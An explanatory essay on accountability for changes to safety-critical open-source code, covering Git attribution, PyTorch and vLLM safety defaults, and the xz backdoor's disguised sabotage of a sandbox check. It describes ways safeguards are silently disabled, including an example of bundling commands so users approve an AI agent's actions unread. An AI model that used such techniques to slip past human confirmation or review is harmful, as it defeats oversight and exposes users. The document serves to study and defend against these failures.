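# Provenance and accountability for AI-assisted changes to safety-critical code

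## How a code change reaches users, and what a safety default is

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and alter. Many of the tools for building and running AI systems are open source, and a company that uses them installs code written by hundreds of strangers. Some of that code protects whoever runs it, for instance by refusing to open a suspicious file or by asking before it deletes something. A change of a few characters can remove such a protection for everyone who installs the next version. To find out who is accountable, people then turn to the software's provenance, the record of who or what wrote, approved and built it.

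That record has become harder to interpret. A contributor may be unverifiable, meaning that others can see the account but cannot check who runs it, or even whether they are human. The code may also come from a coding agent, an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction.

### A one-line change

Take an invented Python library that lets a language model run commands on its user's computer. The library shows the user each command and waits for a yes. One line in its source controls this, and a contributor edits that line:

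```
- ask_before_running = True
+ ask_before_running = False
```

The old line is a safety default, a setting that protects users unless they deliberately switch it off. The change doesn't affect users who had set their own value, because their choice overrides the default in both versions. Everyone else loses the confirmation step when they upgrade, and most of them probably never knew the setting existed.

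Someone could make this edit for a good reason. Suppose that the contributor, Karl, wanted to repair the library's automated tests, which hang because no human is there to answer yes. His change, titled "Fix test timeout", does fix the timeout, but it is also a guardrail-affecting change, meaning any code, configuration or prompt change that alters whether a safeguard works, whatever its stated purpose. The definition depends on the change's effect because an honest title like Karl's can still give a reviewer no warning. It also covers changes that leave the default alone. For example, Karl could have added code that ignores an error in the confirmation window and runs the command anyway, or a prompt instruction telling the model to bundle twenty commands into one request, so that users approve most of them unread.

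Safety-critical code here means code that a safeguard depends on. In the older, narrower sense used by aircraft and reactor engineers, software is safety-critical when its failure could kill people or cause a disaster. These engineers start from a hazard, such as losing control of an engine, trace it back to the functions that could cause it, and must give a regulator evidence about those functions before the machine goes into service. The developers of an open-source library can hardly work that way, because they do not know whether a hobbyist or a hospital will install it, and ordinarily no regulator examines it before release. Karl's line is safety-critical because of what it does inside the library, even though nobody has worked out what accident might follow from it.

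### From the edit to the installed package

At first the edit exists only on Karl's machine. He records it with Git, the program most open-source projects use to keep their history. Each record, called a commit, is a snapshot of the project's files with a message, a date, and the names of an author and a committer. The author wrote the code, and the committer is, in Git's definition, "the person who put a piece of code into Git". The names differ when one person records another's work, but here both are Karl. Both may still be Karl if a coding agent typed the line on his computer, because the agent uses his settings unless someone changes them.

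Karl doesn't have permission to change the project's own copy of the code. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts a large share of open-source projects, he can still propose a change through the "fork and pull" arrangement described in GitHub's *Pull requests*. He can make his own copy of the project as long as he has read access and the owner allows copying. He puts his commit in that copy, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that the project can discuss and then merge or reject.

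Automated checks come next. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, these can include tests, trial builds and scans of the code for security flaws. Projects run them on a server partly because contributors can use a Git option to skip the checks on their own machines. Unfortunately, Karl's change passes because it removes the confirmation step where the tests used to hang.

Review is the human stage, though how much it binds anyone depends on the project's settings. Anyone with read access may comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, and administrators may choose to make approval a condition of merging. Where they do, the rules in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* apply:

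- Only approvals from people with write or administrator permission count.
- Authors cannot approve their own pull requests.
- An approval by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does not count. Nor may the person who assigned a task to Copilot approve the pull request that results, so GitHub in effect treats that person as a kind of author.
- Owners and administrators can merge without any approval at all.

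The decision belongs to Ines, a maintainer, meaning someone who can merge changes or publish releases of a project. She sees a single changed line, passing tests and a title about a timeout. She approves the pull request and merges it, which adds Karl's change to the project's main line of code. According to GitHub, merging requires write permission, so Karl could not have merged the change himself, and he could not have approved it either.

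At this point most users still have the old version, because they install packages rather than copy the source. *The Packaging Flow*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, sets out the further steps needed to publish a Python package. Someone takes a copy of the source, typically the one tagged as the new version. A build tool turns that copy into files for distribution, and someone uploads them to a package service, usually the Python Package Index (PyPI). When a user then runs `pip install`, the installer downloads one of those files and unpacks it. A release pipeline automates the steps that turn source code into the package users install. Ines or a colleague might start it, or it might start automatically whenever someone tags a new version. In every case the upload is separate from the merge, and the user's computer receives the uploaded file, whether or not it matches the source Ines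 reviewed.

That gap is one reason for SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way to users. It distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the code reflects its producer's intent, went through the expected process and wasn't modified after acceptance. Build integrity means that the package was built from that unmodified source, following the producer's build instructions. Attackers have compromised both kinds. A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers got into the build platform and installed a program that inserted malicious behaviour during each build. An attacker at Codecov, which makes software testing tools, used leaked credentials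 to upload a malicious file directly to the location users download from.

Karl's line can reach users without an attacker. The package matches the source, and the source went through review. SLSA does not assess code quality, and it lists weak default credentials, which are similar to a weak safety default, among the threats it does not address. It is debatable whether the change even meets the test of source integrity, because Ines intended to merge a timeout fix, not to stop asking users for permission.

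### What the change leaves behind

Someone who investigates the change a few months later has these records to work with:

| Record | Where it comes from | Can anyone type it freely? |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name, email and date | The contributor's Git settings | Yes |
| Committer's name, email and date | The Git settings of whoever makes the commit | Yes, though some ways of merging replace them |
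| Reviewer | The account that submitted the review | No |
| Build log and test results | The project's automated systems | No, but they expire |

The author and committer fields are weak evidence because Git never checks them. According to Git's manual, the names come from settings on the user's machine, can take any form, and have "no effect on authentication". Options can also override the author and date of a single commit. A Signed-off-by line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, is also unchecked plain text. Cryptographic signatures and attestations (signed, machine-readable statements about software) are harder to fake, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

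GitHub's display can make a typed name look more reliable than it is. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the site links a commit to an account by matching the commit's email address to one on the account. If Karl enters Ines's address in his Git settings, his commit can appear under her profile. This doesn't give him access to anything, but a later reader may conclude that a trusted maintainer wrote the line.

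Merging can also make it harder to tell who wrote what. Many projects "squash" a pull request, combining all its commits into one, and GitHub warns that this loses the information about who authored the separate commits. GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019) announced that the site would credit every author in the pull request as a co-author of the combined commit, but an investigator still cannot tell from that commit which author wrote which line. If a project instead uses GitHub's "rebase" method, which copies the commits one by one onto the main line, GitHub always replaces the committer information.

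The reviewer's name is better evidence. SLSA defines uploading and reviewing as actions that require a person or program to authenticate, meaning to log in or present a credential. Karl cannot record Ines as his reviewer unless he controls her account. The record shows that the change was approved from her account, but not whether she was the one using it, read the line, or understood what it did.

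Build logs and test results are hard to forge from outside because machines produce them, but they are eventually deleted. GitHub used to keep check results for more than 400 days. Since 1 October 2026 it has deleted them on the same schedule as the detailed logs, according to GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). The default is 90 days, which private projects can extend to 400 but public projects cannot extend, according to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses*. The shorter limit therefore applies to open-source projects, whose users are strangers and may take a long time to notice a problem. If someone traces a loss to Karl's line in the fifth month, the freely typed author name will remain, but the test results will be gone unless the project exported them in time.

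### Four questions in one word

"Who is accountable for this change?" can mean any of four things:

1. Who wrote the change?
2. Who approved it?
3. Who shipped it?
4. Who must repair the harm, or pay for it?

Of these, AI has unsettled authorship the most. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, an article for the news site Infobae, reported that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The figure comes from the securities filing Anthropic made before its planned stock-market listing. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or give the share of this code that goes into use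 without human retouching. It describes engineers who increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. When the same model writes nearly all of a company's code, knowing who wrote a change does little to help anyone decide whom to hold responsible. That depends more on who gave the instructions and who approved the result. It is also unclear how closely anyone reads the code when each engineer contributes so much more of it.

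In the example, Ines is most naturally the approver, since she accepted the change on the project's behalf. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the specification on producing source code, lets an "untrusted person" such as Karl propose and review changes but not approve them. A "trusted person" may also approve them. *Source* also defines a separate role, the "trusted robot", for automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no one can influence unilaterally. A coding agent fits that role awkwardly because one person's typed request largely determines what the agent produces, even if that person cannot alter its code.

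Shipping a change can involve yet another person. If a colleague of Ines tagged the new version, that colleague shipped Karl's line, perhaps without ever looking at it. If a pipeline published the version automatically, it may be most accurate to say that whoever set up the pipeline and left it running shipped the line. At Codecov, an intruder used leaked credentials to get a malicious file to users, so even a careful study of the project's authors and reviewers would have missed the intruder.

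Commits and build logs don't settle who must repair the fault or pay for the harm. Ines can restore the old default and publish a new version the same afternoon, which protects people who upgrade but not those who stay on the faulty version. It also doesn't help someone whose files the model has already deleted. Who owes that person money depends on contracts, licences and statutes, and it could be a company that built a product on the library but had no part in writing, approving or shipping the line.

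## Two safety defaults in AI frameworks: PyTorch's model loading and vLLM's remote code setting

Opening an AI model can run its publisher's code on the user's computer. Two widely used frameworks have a setting that guards against this. PyTorch, a library for building and training models, changed its default to the safer value in 2025 after months of warnings, which broke some third-party software. vLLM, which runs language models and serves their answers, already defaulted to the safer value, but two of its files ignored the setting even when a user had explicitly chosen the safer value.

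### Why opening a model can run code

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, but many PyTorch models come as pickle files, which can also run code. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that the loader follows to rebuild the saved objects, and some of them make the loader import a function and call it. Pickle needs this to rebuild complicated objects, but it doesn't restrict which functions a file may call. Whoever made the file can therefore choose what code runs on the machine that opens it, and that code runs during loading, before anyone has used the model.

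A PyTorch developer who posts as mikaylagawarecki called this "inherently unsafe" in *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice of PyTorch's new default. The notice cites the case of an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who attacked training on a large computing cluster, partly by planting malicious code in checkpoints (the files that save a training run's progress).

Other models openly come with code. Many publishers share models on the Hugging Face Hub website, and users load them with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which contains code for common model designs. If a design is new, the publisher can put Python files next to the weights, and an entry named `auto_map` in the model's configuration points the library to them. The model won't work without that code, so the user has to decide whether to trust the publisher. Users allow the code to run by setting `trust_remote_code`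 to True; it is False by default. vLLM has the same setting because it uses Hugging Face's code to load parts of many models. According to vLLM's *Supported Models*, users set it to True to run a compatible custom model from the Hub.

### PyTorch changes its default

The `weights_only` setting of PyTorch's `torch.load` function controls how it loads a saved file. When the setting is False, the function follows any instructions in the pickle file. When it is True, a restricted loader blocks imports requested by the file and calls only functions and classes on an approved list. That list includes only what is needed to rebuild ordinary tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights. The default was False until version 2.6, so only users who knew to change the setting were protected.

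PyTorch began warning users about the coming change in version 2.4, in July 2024. The notice followed in November, after the project merged the change as pull request #137602. The change reached the nightlies (daily test builds) first, then version 2.6 in January 2025. In the release announcement, PyTorch described it as an important security measure and said it would break compatibility, whereas the notice had said only that it would "incrementally improve the safety of torch.load".

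After the change, files of plain tensors still loaded. Files containing a whole model object, which PyTorch already advised against saving, failed unless the user set `weights_only` back to False. For files with other contents, such as NumPy arrays, users had to add the missing classes to the approved list one at a time, using the error message as a guide. The notice also recommended TorchFix, a tool that finds every place where a program calls `torch.load` without setting `weights_only`.

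Several developers preferred a quicker repair. vviitani-amd proposed adding `weights_only=False` to the loading calls in fairseq, a toolkit for training language and translation models, so that it would keep working as before. aiknownc proposed the same change for Audiocraft, an audio-generation library whose models had stopped loading, but left unchanged one file that already set the value to True. ahmetozer27 also proposed this change in *Fix torch checkpoint loading* and quoted the new error message, which lists this repair first, with the warning "Do it only if you got the file from a trusted source."

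All three changes affect guardrails and have an honest purpose, much like Karl's timeout fix. A developer who knows where the project's own models come from may be right to make them. But the same line of code also opens files that the project's users got elsewhere, and those users never see the warning.

Leaving `weights_only` unset also caused problems. PyPOTS, a Python library, called `torch.load` without setting it. According to a bug report, this meant that a crafted file could run code on PyTorch versions up to 2.5, and that the library's own legitimate model files wouldn't load from 2.6 on. Lightning AI, which makes a popular training library on top of PyTorch, also left the choice to PyTorch unless a user passed a value. In the same change, it set its automated tests to ignore PyTorch's warning about loading with `weights_only=False`.

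Users can tell from the notice whom to complain to, because mikaylagawarecki asked them to file an issue and tag that account. The notice includes the pull request's number, but it doesn't name the people who wrote, reviewed or merged it, and it doesn't mention AI help. Readers have to look for those names in the pull request itself.

### Flaws in the protected mode

PyTorch's documentation treated loading with `weights_only=True` as safe, but a file could still run code in that mode. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering the flaw. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws.) The entry *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) in OSV, an open vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. The fix seems to have been a change by mikaylagawarecki that stopped `torch.load`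 from passing some files to a different loader when `weights_only=True` was set.

Version 2.6 contained both this fix and the new default, so people who upgraded in January were protected well before the flaw was published on 18 April 2025. The flaw exposed careful users of older versions, who had read the documentation and turned the protection on themselves. Zhou pointed out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that users chose True because they knew False was dangerous.

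OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes another flaw later found in the restricted loader (`weights_only=True`). A malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and perhaps run code, until PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. Even a sound loader protects only the loading step. vLLM loaded users' tensors with `weights_only=True` but did not check that they were well formed, so the next operation on a malformed tensor could write outside its allotted memory (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2018*). A reviewer who sees `weights_only=True` in a pull request therefore knows what the developer intended and has some evidence, though not proof, that the file is harmless.

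### vLLM overrides its own setting

vLLM has had to repair its handling of `trust_remote_code` at least three times. In the first case, which Debian's *CVE-2025-66448* describes, the configuration code for one family of NVIDIA models followed the `auto_map` entry and ran whatever it pointed to, even if the caller had set `trust_remote_code` to False. vLLM fixed that in version 0.11.1. A second flaw was broader. As Mondoo's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* explains, vLLM loaded code through `auto_map` entries while it was starting up and working out which model it had, without checking the setting at all.

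The third case came to light in March 2026, in a security advisory, vLLM's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in NemotronVL and KimiK25* (2026). The two models, from NVIDIA and the Chinese lab Moonshot, take images as well as text. In the NVIDIA model's file, one line loads the part that handles images. In the Kimi file, one line loads the tool that prepares them. Both lines call Hugging Face's code, and both passed it a fixed value of True. A user who had started vLLM with the setting at False could therefore still end up running a publisher's code, through the image component. The remedy in the advisory is to pass on the user's own choice:

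```
- trust_remote_code=True
+ trust_remote_code=self.config.model_config.trust_remote_code
```

The advisory also recommends a clear error message when a model needs remote code and the user hasn't agreed to it. Without one, a developer who hits an unexplained loading failure may be tempted to write True again.

OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists fifteen affected releases, from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1. Far fewer people were probably exposed than those figures suggest. They had to load a malicious repository that used one of these two model types while refusing remote code. The override made no difference to anyone who had already allowed remote code, and *Kimi K2.5*, vLLM's own recipe for running that model, includes the option that allows it. The advisory describes what an attacker could do but reports no actual attack.

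Red Hat's bug tracker entry *CVE-2026-4944 vllm* (2026) describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of the two earlier ones. This may be fair for the NVIDIA file but is doubtful for the Kimi file. The Kimi recipe specifies vLLM 0.15.0 or later, and the project had made its first repair in 0.11.1. So somebody probably wrote the Kimi line, and somebody else accepted it, after vLLM had already fixed the same kind of mistake once.

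### Changing a default and overriding it

PyTorch edited a default, and the two vLLM files overrode one. The main difference is in what happens to a user who has made a choice. An edited default leaves that user alone, as Karl's did. PyTorch edited another one in `torch.hub`, which downloads models from code repositories. It used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after only a warning, and since PyTorch's *torch 2.11.0* it asks the user first. Users who had explicitly chosen to trust a repository, or not to, saw no change. (PyTorch also removed the old warn-only option, so anyone who had asked for it by name had to update their code.)

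An override takes the choice away from the user without any visible sign. The documentation still describes the setting correctly, the default is still False, and the configuration still shows the value the user typed. A reviewer can catch an edited default by watching the line that defines it, but an override can be in any file that uses the setting, so catching one requires review rules that also cover the code that passes the value on.

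Code can also override a user's setting without appearing to. ZhanqiuHu (2026), in a vLLM pull request titled *Revert "[Bugfix] Disable TRTLLM attention with KV transfer enabled"*, traced a fault to code that converted a setting to text and then tested that text as a true/false value. Python treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "False", so the feature turned on whatever the user had chosen. That setting controlled how the program arranged its memory and was unrelated to safety. But the same mistake in the handling of `trust_remote_code` would have had the same effect as the two hardcoded lines, and a search for `trust_remote_code=True` would not have found it.

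The fairseq proposal is harder to classify. PyTorch's users here are fairseq's developers, and writing `weights_only=False` is a choice PyTorch offers them. But someone who runs fairseq, having heard that PyTorch is now safe by default, might well see it as an override. I would call it an override only if the software offered that person a choice and then ignored it. vLLM did, so its case is the clearer failure, although opening a malicious file is equally harmful in both cases.

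### Who wrote the two lines

vLLM shipped the repair first and explained it afterwards. Version 0.18.0, which combined 445 commits from 213 contributors, came out some days before the advisory. In the release notes, vLLM left the fix out of the highlights and gave it one line further down, under "Security". Projects commonly work in this order so that a safe version exists by the time attackers can read the details. The account russellb published the advisory on 26 March 2026. PyTorch's users had seen warnings and then error messages on their own screens. A vLLM user who had set the value to False saw nothing unusual before the repair, and had to follow release notes or security bulletins to learn of it.

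Companies that build on vLLM had to include the fix in their own products. The entry for *CVE-2026-27893* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists several Red Hat products that contain the flawed code. The build numbers of the first safe versions look like timestamps, and if they are, Red Hat built them between 8 April and 19 May. On 28 May, two months after vLLM's fix, the same two files appeared in Red Hat's tracker under a second CVE number. A company that tracks flaws by CVE number could easily count this flaw twice.

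The repair is easier to trace than the mistake. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), another copy of the public record, links to the repair, pull request #36192 and a commit beginning 00bd08e. It lists the source of the discovery as "UNKNOWN". Neither it nor the advisory's description identifies the commits that introduced the two lines, or the people who wrote and approved them. An investigator would have to look up each line in the project's Git history and follow it back to a pull request. That can work well, as in ZhanqiuHu's case, where anyone can see that ZhanqiuHu proposed the change but lacked permission to merge it, that an AI reviewer from Google found no issues, and that a maintainer, NickLucche, asked a question before approving and merging the change.

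Neither the advisory nor the release notes indicate that AI wrote either hardcoded line or the fix. Contributors to vLLM must now disclose substantial AI help in the pull request and mark it in the commit, and the person who submits the code must review every changed line. By mid-March 2026 the project also had separate instructions for coding agents, which warned that breaking the rules could lead to an automatic ban. Some vLLM commits from early 2026 name Claude as a co-author, though most name no AI. An unmarked commit is weak evidence that a person wrote the code, because the label depends on the contributor's honesty and the older of the two lines may well predate the rule.

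A change to the same setting in another project did disclose the use of AI. In March 2026 Boyd (2026), using an NVIDIA account and email address, opened a pull request titled *fix: Use trust_remote_code_for_model() in all from_pretrained calls* for the company's SafeSynthesizer software. Some of NVIDIA's own models wouldn't load because parts of the program did not pass `trust_remote_code=True`. Boyd's change sent all `from_pretrained` calls through one function that supplies True for any model published under NVIDIA's name. Both the description and the commit are labelled "Made with Cursor", which is an AI code editor. Boyd also put the lack of user choice on record by opening a separate issue about making the behaviour configurable. The one colleague who commented praised the tidying-up, spotted a bug in the handling of file paths, and suggested dealing with user choice later. The pull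 request was still a draft in April. The label shows that Boyd used an AI tool, but not whether Boyd or the tool decided to trust those models.

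## The xz backdoor: a maintainer nobody could identify

The public record of vLLM's flaw does not identify the people who wrote the two lines. For XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on nearly every Linux system, Git does list an author of the malicious commits, Jia Tan. Whoever used that account contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 published a release with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that installed it. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, points out that nobody has identified the person or people behind the name.

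### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. For years he maintained the software alone and in his own time, and other people's patches often waited, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a small file of editor settings, to 29 October 2021. The patches that followed seem fine even in hindsight, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

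A contribution to another project, the libarchive library, looks worse. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes a report that in 2021 the account JiaT75 replaced a safe printing function there with a less secure one, and that nobody noticed at the time.

In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the xz mailing list that Collin hadn't merged one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Both kept writing, and in June Kumar complained, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues, and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On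 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. They were probably fakes created to put pressure on Collin. The effect of that pressure is less clear. Collin had said in his first reply to Ens, before most of the complaints arrived, that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. Jia Tan's useful work may already have persuaded him, and the emails may only have hurried him.

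Jia Tan then gained control in small steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan could do |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Receive bug reports sent to the project, along with Collin |
| By 30 December 2022 | Merge code without asking Collin |
| March 2023 | Sign the version tag for release 5.4.2, and receive reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service |
| By 4 May 2023 | Create and sign the files that users download, starting with 5.4.3 |
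| January 2024 | Control the project's web page |

Jia Tan signed the tag for 5.4.2, but Collin created and signed the files. Collin gave this account in the commit-by-commit review that Tukaani, the group of projects that includes XZ Utils, published in May 2024. It corrects the *Timeline*, which says that Jia Tan built 5.4.2 too. Each step in the table is an ordinary favour to a busy maintainer. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches that Jia Tan wrote across several GitHub projects. Few of them did any harm.

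### A backdoor in two halves

XZ Utils publishes each release as a tarball, an archive of source code from which Linux distributions build their own packages. A tarball normally contains some files that aren't in the Git repository, because build tools generate them when the maintainer creates the tarball. A difference between the tarball and the repository is therefore not suspicious in itself.

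Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release tarball. On 23 February 2024 the account committed test files that held most of the malicious code in disguised form. Compression libraries need to be tested on damaged and unusual files, and the project had long warned that many of its test files were made by hand and had no readable source. The trigger was in an altered copy of a build script, `build-to-host.m4`, which was in the version 5.6.0 tarball published the next day but not in the repository. When a distribution built its package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma, the library part of XZ Utils. Someone who read the whole repository would have found odd test files but nothing that used them.

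The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that handles remote logins on Linux machines. The program doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages a machine's services, and systemd's library depended on liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor took over a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key, which let the attacker run commands without logging in.

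Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on his Debian test system had become slow. He made the attack public on 29 March in Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, where he reported that a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and at first suspected Debian's package rather than xz itself.

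On 4 March, more than three weeks before the disclosure, developers at Red Hat started seeing errors from Valgrind, an automated tool that had picked up a symptom of the backdoor. Jia Tan, a trusted maintainer, committed a supposed fix on 8 March, which the *Timeline* calls a misdirection, and the next day replaced the test files with versions that no longer caused the errors. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours. By late March the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and the fast-moving openSUSE Tumbleweed. LWN judged that Freund had probably caught it before anyone used it.

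### The dot that switched off a sandbox

Jia Tan also made a change that affected a guardrail and had no obvious connection to remote logins. Version 5.6.0 had introduced support for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to the rest of the machine. This sandbox limits the damage if a malicious archive hijacks the `xz` command.

Before building the program, the build system has to find out whether the machine supports Landlock. The old check only looked for a particular header file. A commit by Jia Tan dated 26 February 2024, with a title that began "Build: Fix Linux Landlock feature test", explained that this wasn't enough, because the necessary system calls could still be missing. The new check compiles a tiny C program that refers to those calls. If the program compiles, the build includes the sandbox. If not, the build leaves it out. sjw (2024), replying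 to Freund on the same mailing list, posted the change to the file for CMake, one of the project's two build systems. It includes these lines:

```
+        #include <sys/prctl.h>
+.
+        void my_sandbox(void)
```

The dot isn't valid C. The tiny program could never compile, so CMake concluded on every machine that Landlock was unavailable.

A reviewer had little chance of noticing the dot. The explanation in the commit message is correct, and the new test looks stricter than the old one. The same commit changed the other build system, Autotools, where sjw could not reproduce the fault, so anyone who tested that build would have seen a working sandbox. In the diff of the CMake file, the dot sits at the left margin beside the plus sign that marks an added line, where it is easy to mistake for a speck on the screen. David Andersen, replying to a post by Anderson about the discovery, admitted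 missing it "despite having been primed to look for something evil".

Running the build wouldn't have helped much either. The check is designed to let compilation fail on some machines, and it treats every failure as a sign that the machine is too old. The build then continues without an error unless the person running it has explicitly required the sandbox. Falling back quietly is also normal for this kind of protection. In the Tukaani review, Collin defends similar behaviour in a related program because the program otherwise wouldn't run at all on a system without sandbox support. The setting still showed the protection as on, as with vLLM's two hardcoded lines.

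Collin probably approved the dot himself. Git lists him as the committer, so according to the *Timeline*, either he missed it or someone forged the record. Forgery is unlikely because Collin's review found no evidence of a faked committer, although the commits weren't signed. If he did approve the change, it got past a second person, who knew the code better than anyone.

Collin (2024) removed the dot on 30 March in the commit *CMake: Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check*, adding only, "It never enabled it." The dot on its own could be a typo, so the word "sabotaged" depends on what else Jia Tan did that month. I think sabotage is much more likely, but a typo would have disabled the sandbox just as completely.

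The practical damage was small because only CMake builds of 5.6.1 lost the sandbox, and sjw knew of no distribution that used CMake for xz. A Landlock newsletter on Openwall (2024) described the sabotage as a clear sign that Landlock hinders attackers. That may be right, but the sandbox protected the `xz` command and the backdoor was in the library, so Jia Tan's reason for the change is still unknown.

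People have honest reasons to turn this sandbox off. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *Consider building with --disable-sandbox*, developers openly discuss doing so because it causes trouble in containers (isolated environments for running software). The build log quoted there shows that the Landlock check returned "yes". A project could require that result whenever it builds on a machine known to support Landlock, and the stray dot would then have stopped the build.

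### What the signature proved

Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the tarballs of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The signatures were genuine. Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora had stored Jia Tan's public key since May 2023 and that the old and new tarballs had apparently been signed with the same key. Persson thought that either the attacker had prepared for a long time, or someone had stolen an honest developer's key and probably all of that developer's other credentials.

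The signature was equally consistent with a malicious maintainer and a stolen key. It proved that the signer had the same key as before and that nobody had altered the tarball since it was signed. It did not show who held the key, what that person intended, or whether the tarball matched the public source. Freund thought theft was less likely because the committer had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists.

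For about nine months, anyone who trusted Jia Tan's signature got clean software. Collin later checked the tarballs that Jia Tan had signed for versions 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and 5.2.12, and found nothing malicious in them.

A comparison would have been more informative. Before the release of 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the tarball had the wrong file permissions. He compared it with one he had made himself, found no other difference, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have turned up the altered script. (Build attestations, which tie a package to the source and workflow that produced it, are meant to close this gap.)

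The other records also misled people. Outsiders studied the time zones in the commits for clues to where Jia Tan lived. One commit that looked suspicious carried Collin's name because the two had agreed to credit him, since he had written much of the code. In another case, Jia Tan wrote code at Collin's request, and Collin made small edits and committed it under Jia Tan's name, again by agreement. On 5 April, GitHub closed all the project's pull requests, but its log wrongly recorded that Collin had closed them.

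Collin also bore most of the consequences. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and restored it on 2 April. Collin spent the next two months reviewing Jia Tan's work and published clean releases on 29 May. A copy of the project's author list on Rust Digger now includes Jia Tan as a "special author", with blame for "the team behind him" and a note that he vanished on discovery.

### Would an identity check have stopped it?

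In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, asked its members for a way for developers to prove they are real people without a central identity database. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes the response. The Linux kernel project already has a "web of trust", in which two existing developers must sign each newcomer's cryptographic key. But the relationships must be public, and one administrator maintains all the keys by hand.

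The proposed replacement uses personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real and unique person and reveal nothing else. Affinidi, a company developing the system, says an employer, a government authority or the Linux Foundation could issue the credential. Maintainers who know the contributor would then add signed statements vouching for them. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), a talk for a Linux conference in Prague that October, proposed that kernel.org adopt this approach and called it ready for use.

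Such credentials might have worked better against Kumar and Ens than against Jia Tan. If the mailing list had required a credential for each user, one person could not have posed as several complaining users, and this matters more now that AI can run fake accounts cheaply. But few lists would want to turn away everyone who has a complaint but no credential. Jia Tan may well have been a real person with a real passport, and maintainers would have been glad to vouch for such a helpful colleague. Affinidi concedes that under the existing system patient attackers only have to become someone the community trusts, but its own proposal relies on the same trust.

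Some people therefore want projects to demand a legal name. That would at least give investigators somewhere to start, provided that the name was genuine and the person lived within reach of a court. LF Decentralized Trust considers a state the most likely culprit in the xz case, though this is unproven, and a state can issue its agents authentic papers in any name. The requirement would burden honest volunteers more. Some contribute under pseudonyms for privacy or safety, and others would not bother to send identity documents to a stranger just to fix a bug. Nobody knows how many would leave, but losing even a few would matter to a project like xz, because a shortage of help gave Jia Tan an opening.

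Researchers have also looked for warning signs in contributors' behaviour. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* proposes combining social signals, such as pressure on a maintainer, with technical ones, and *Beneath the Mask* (2025) asks whether contribution data can expose malicious personas. But Jia Tan mostly behaved like a good maintainer. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits and concluded that it remains hard to tell such an attacker from an enthusiastic, honest contributor. A detector that flagged everyone who took on several jobs in an understaffed project would mostly flag honest contributors the project depends on.

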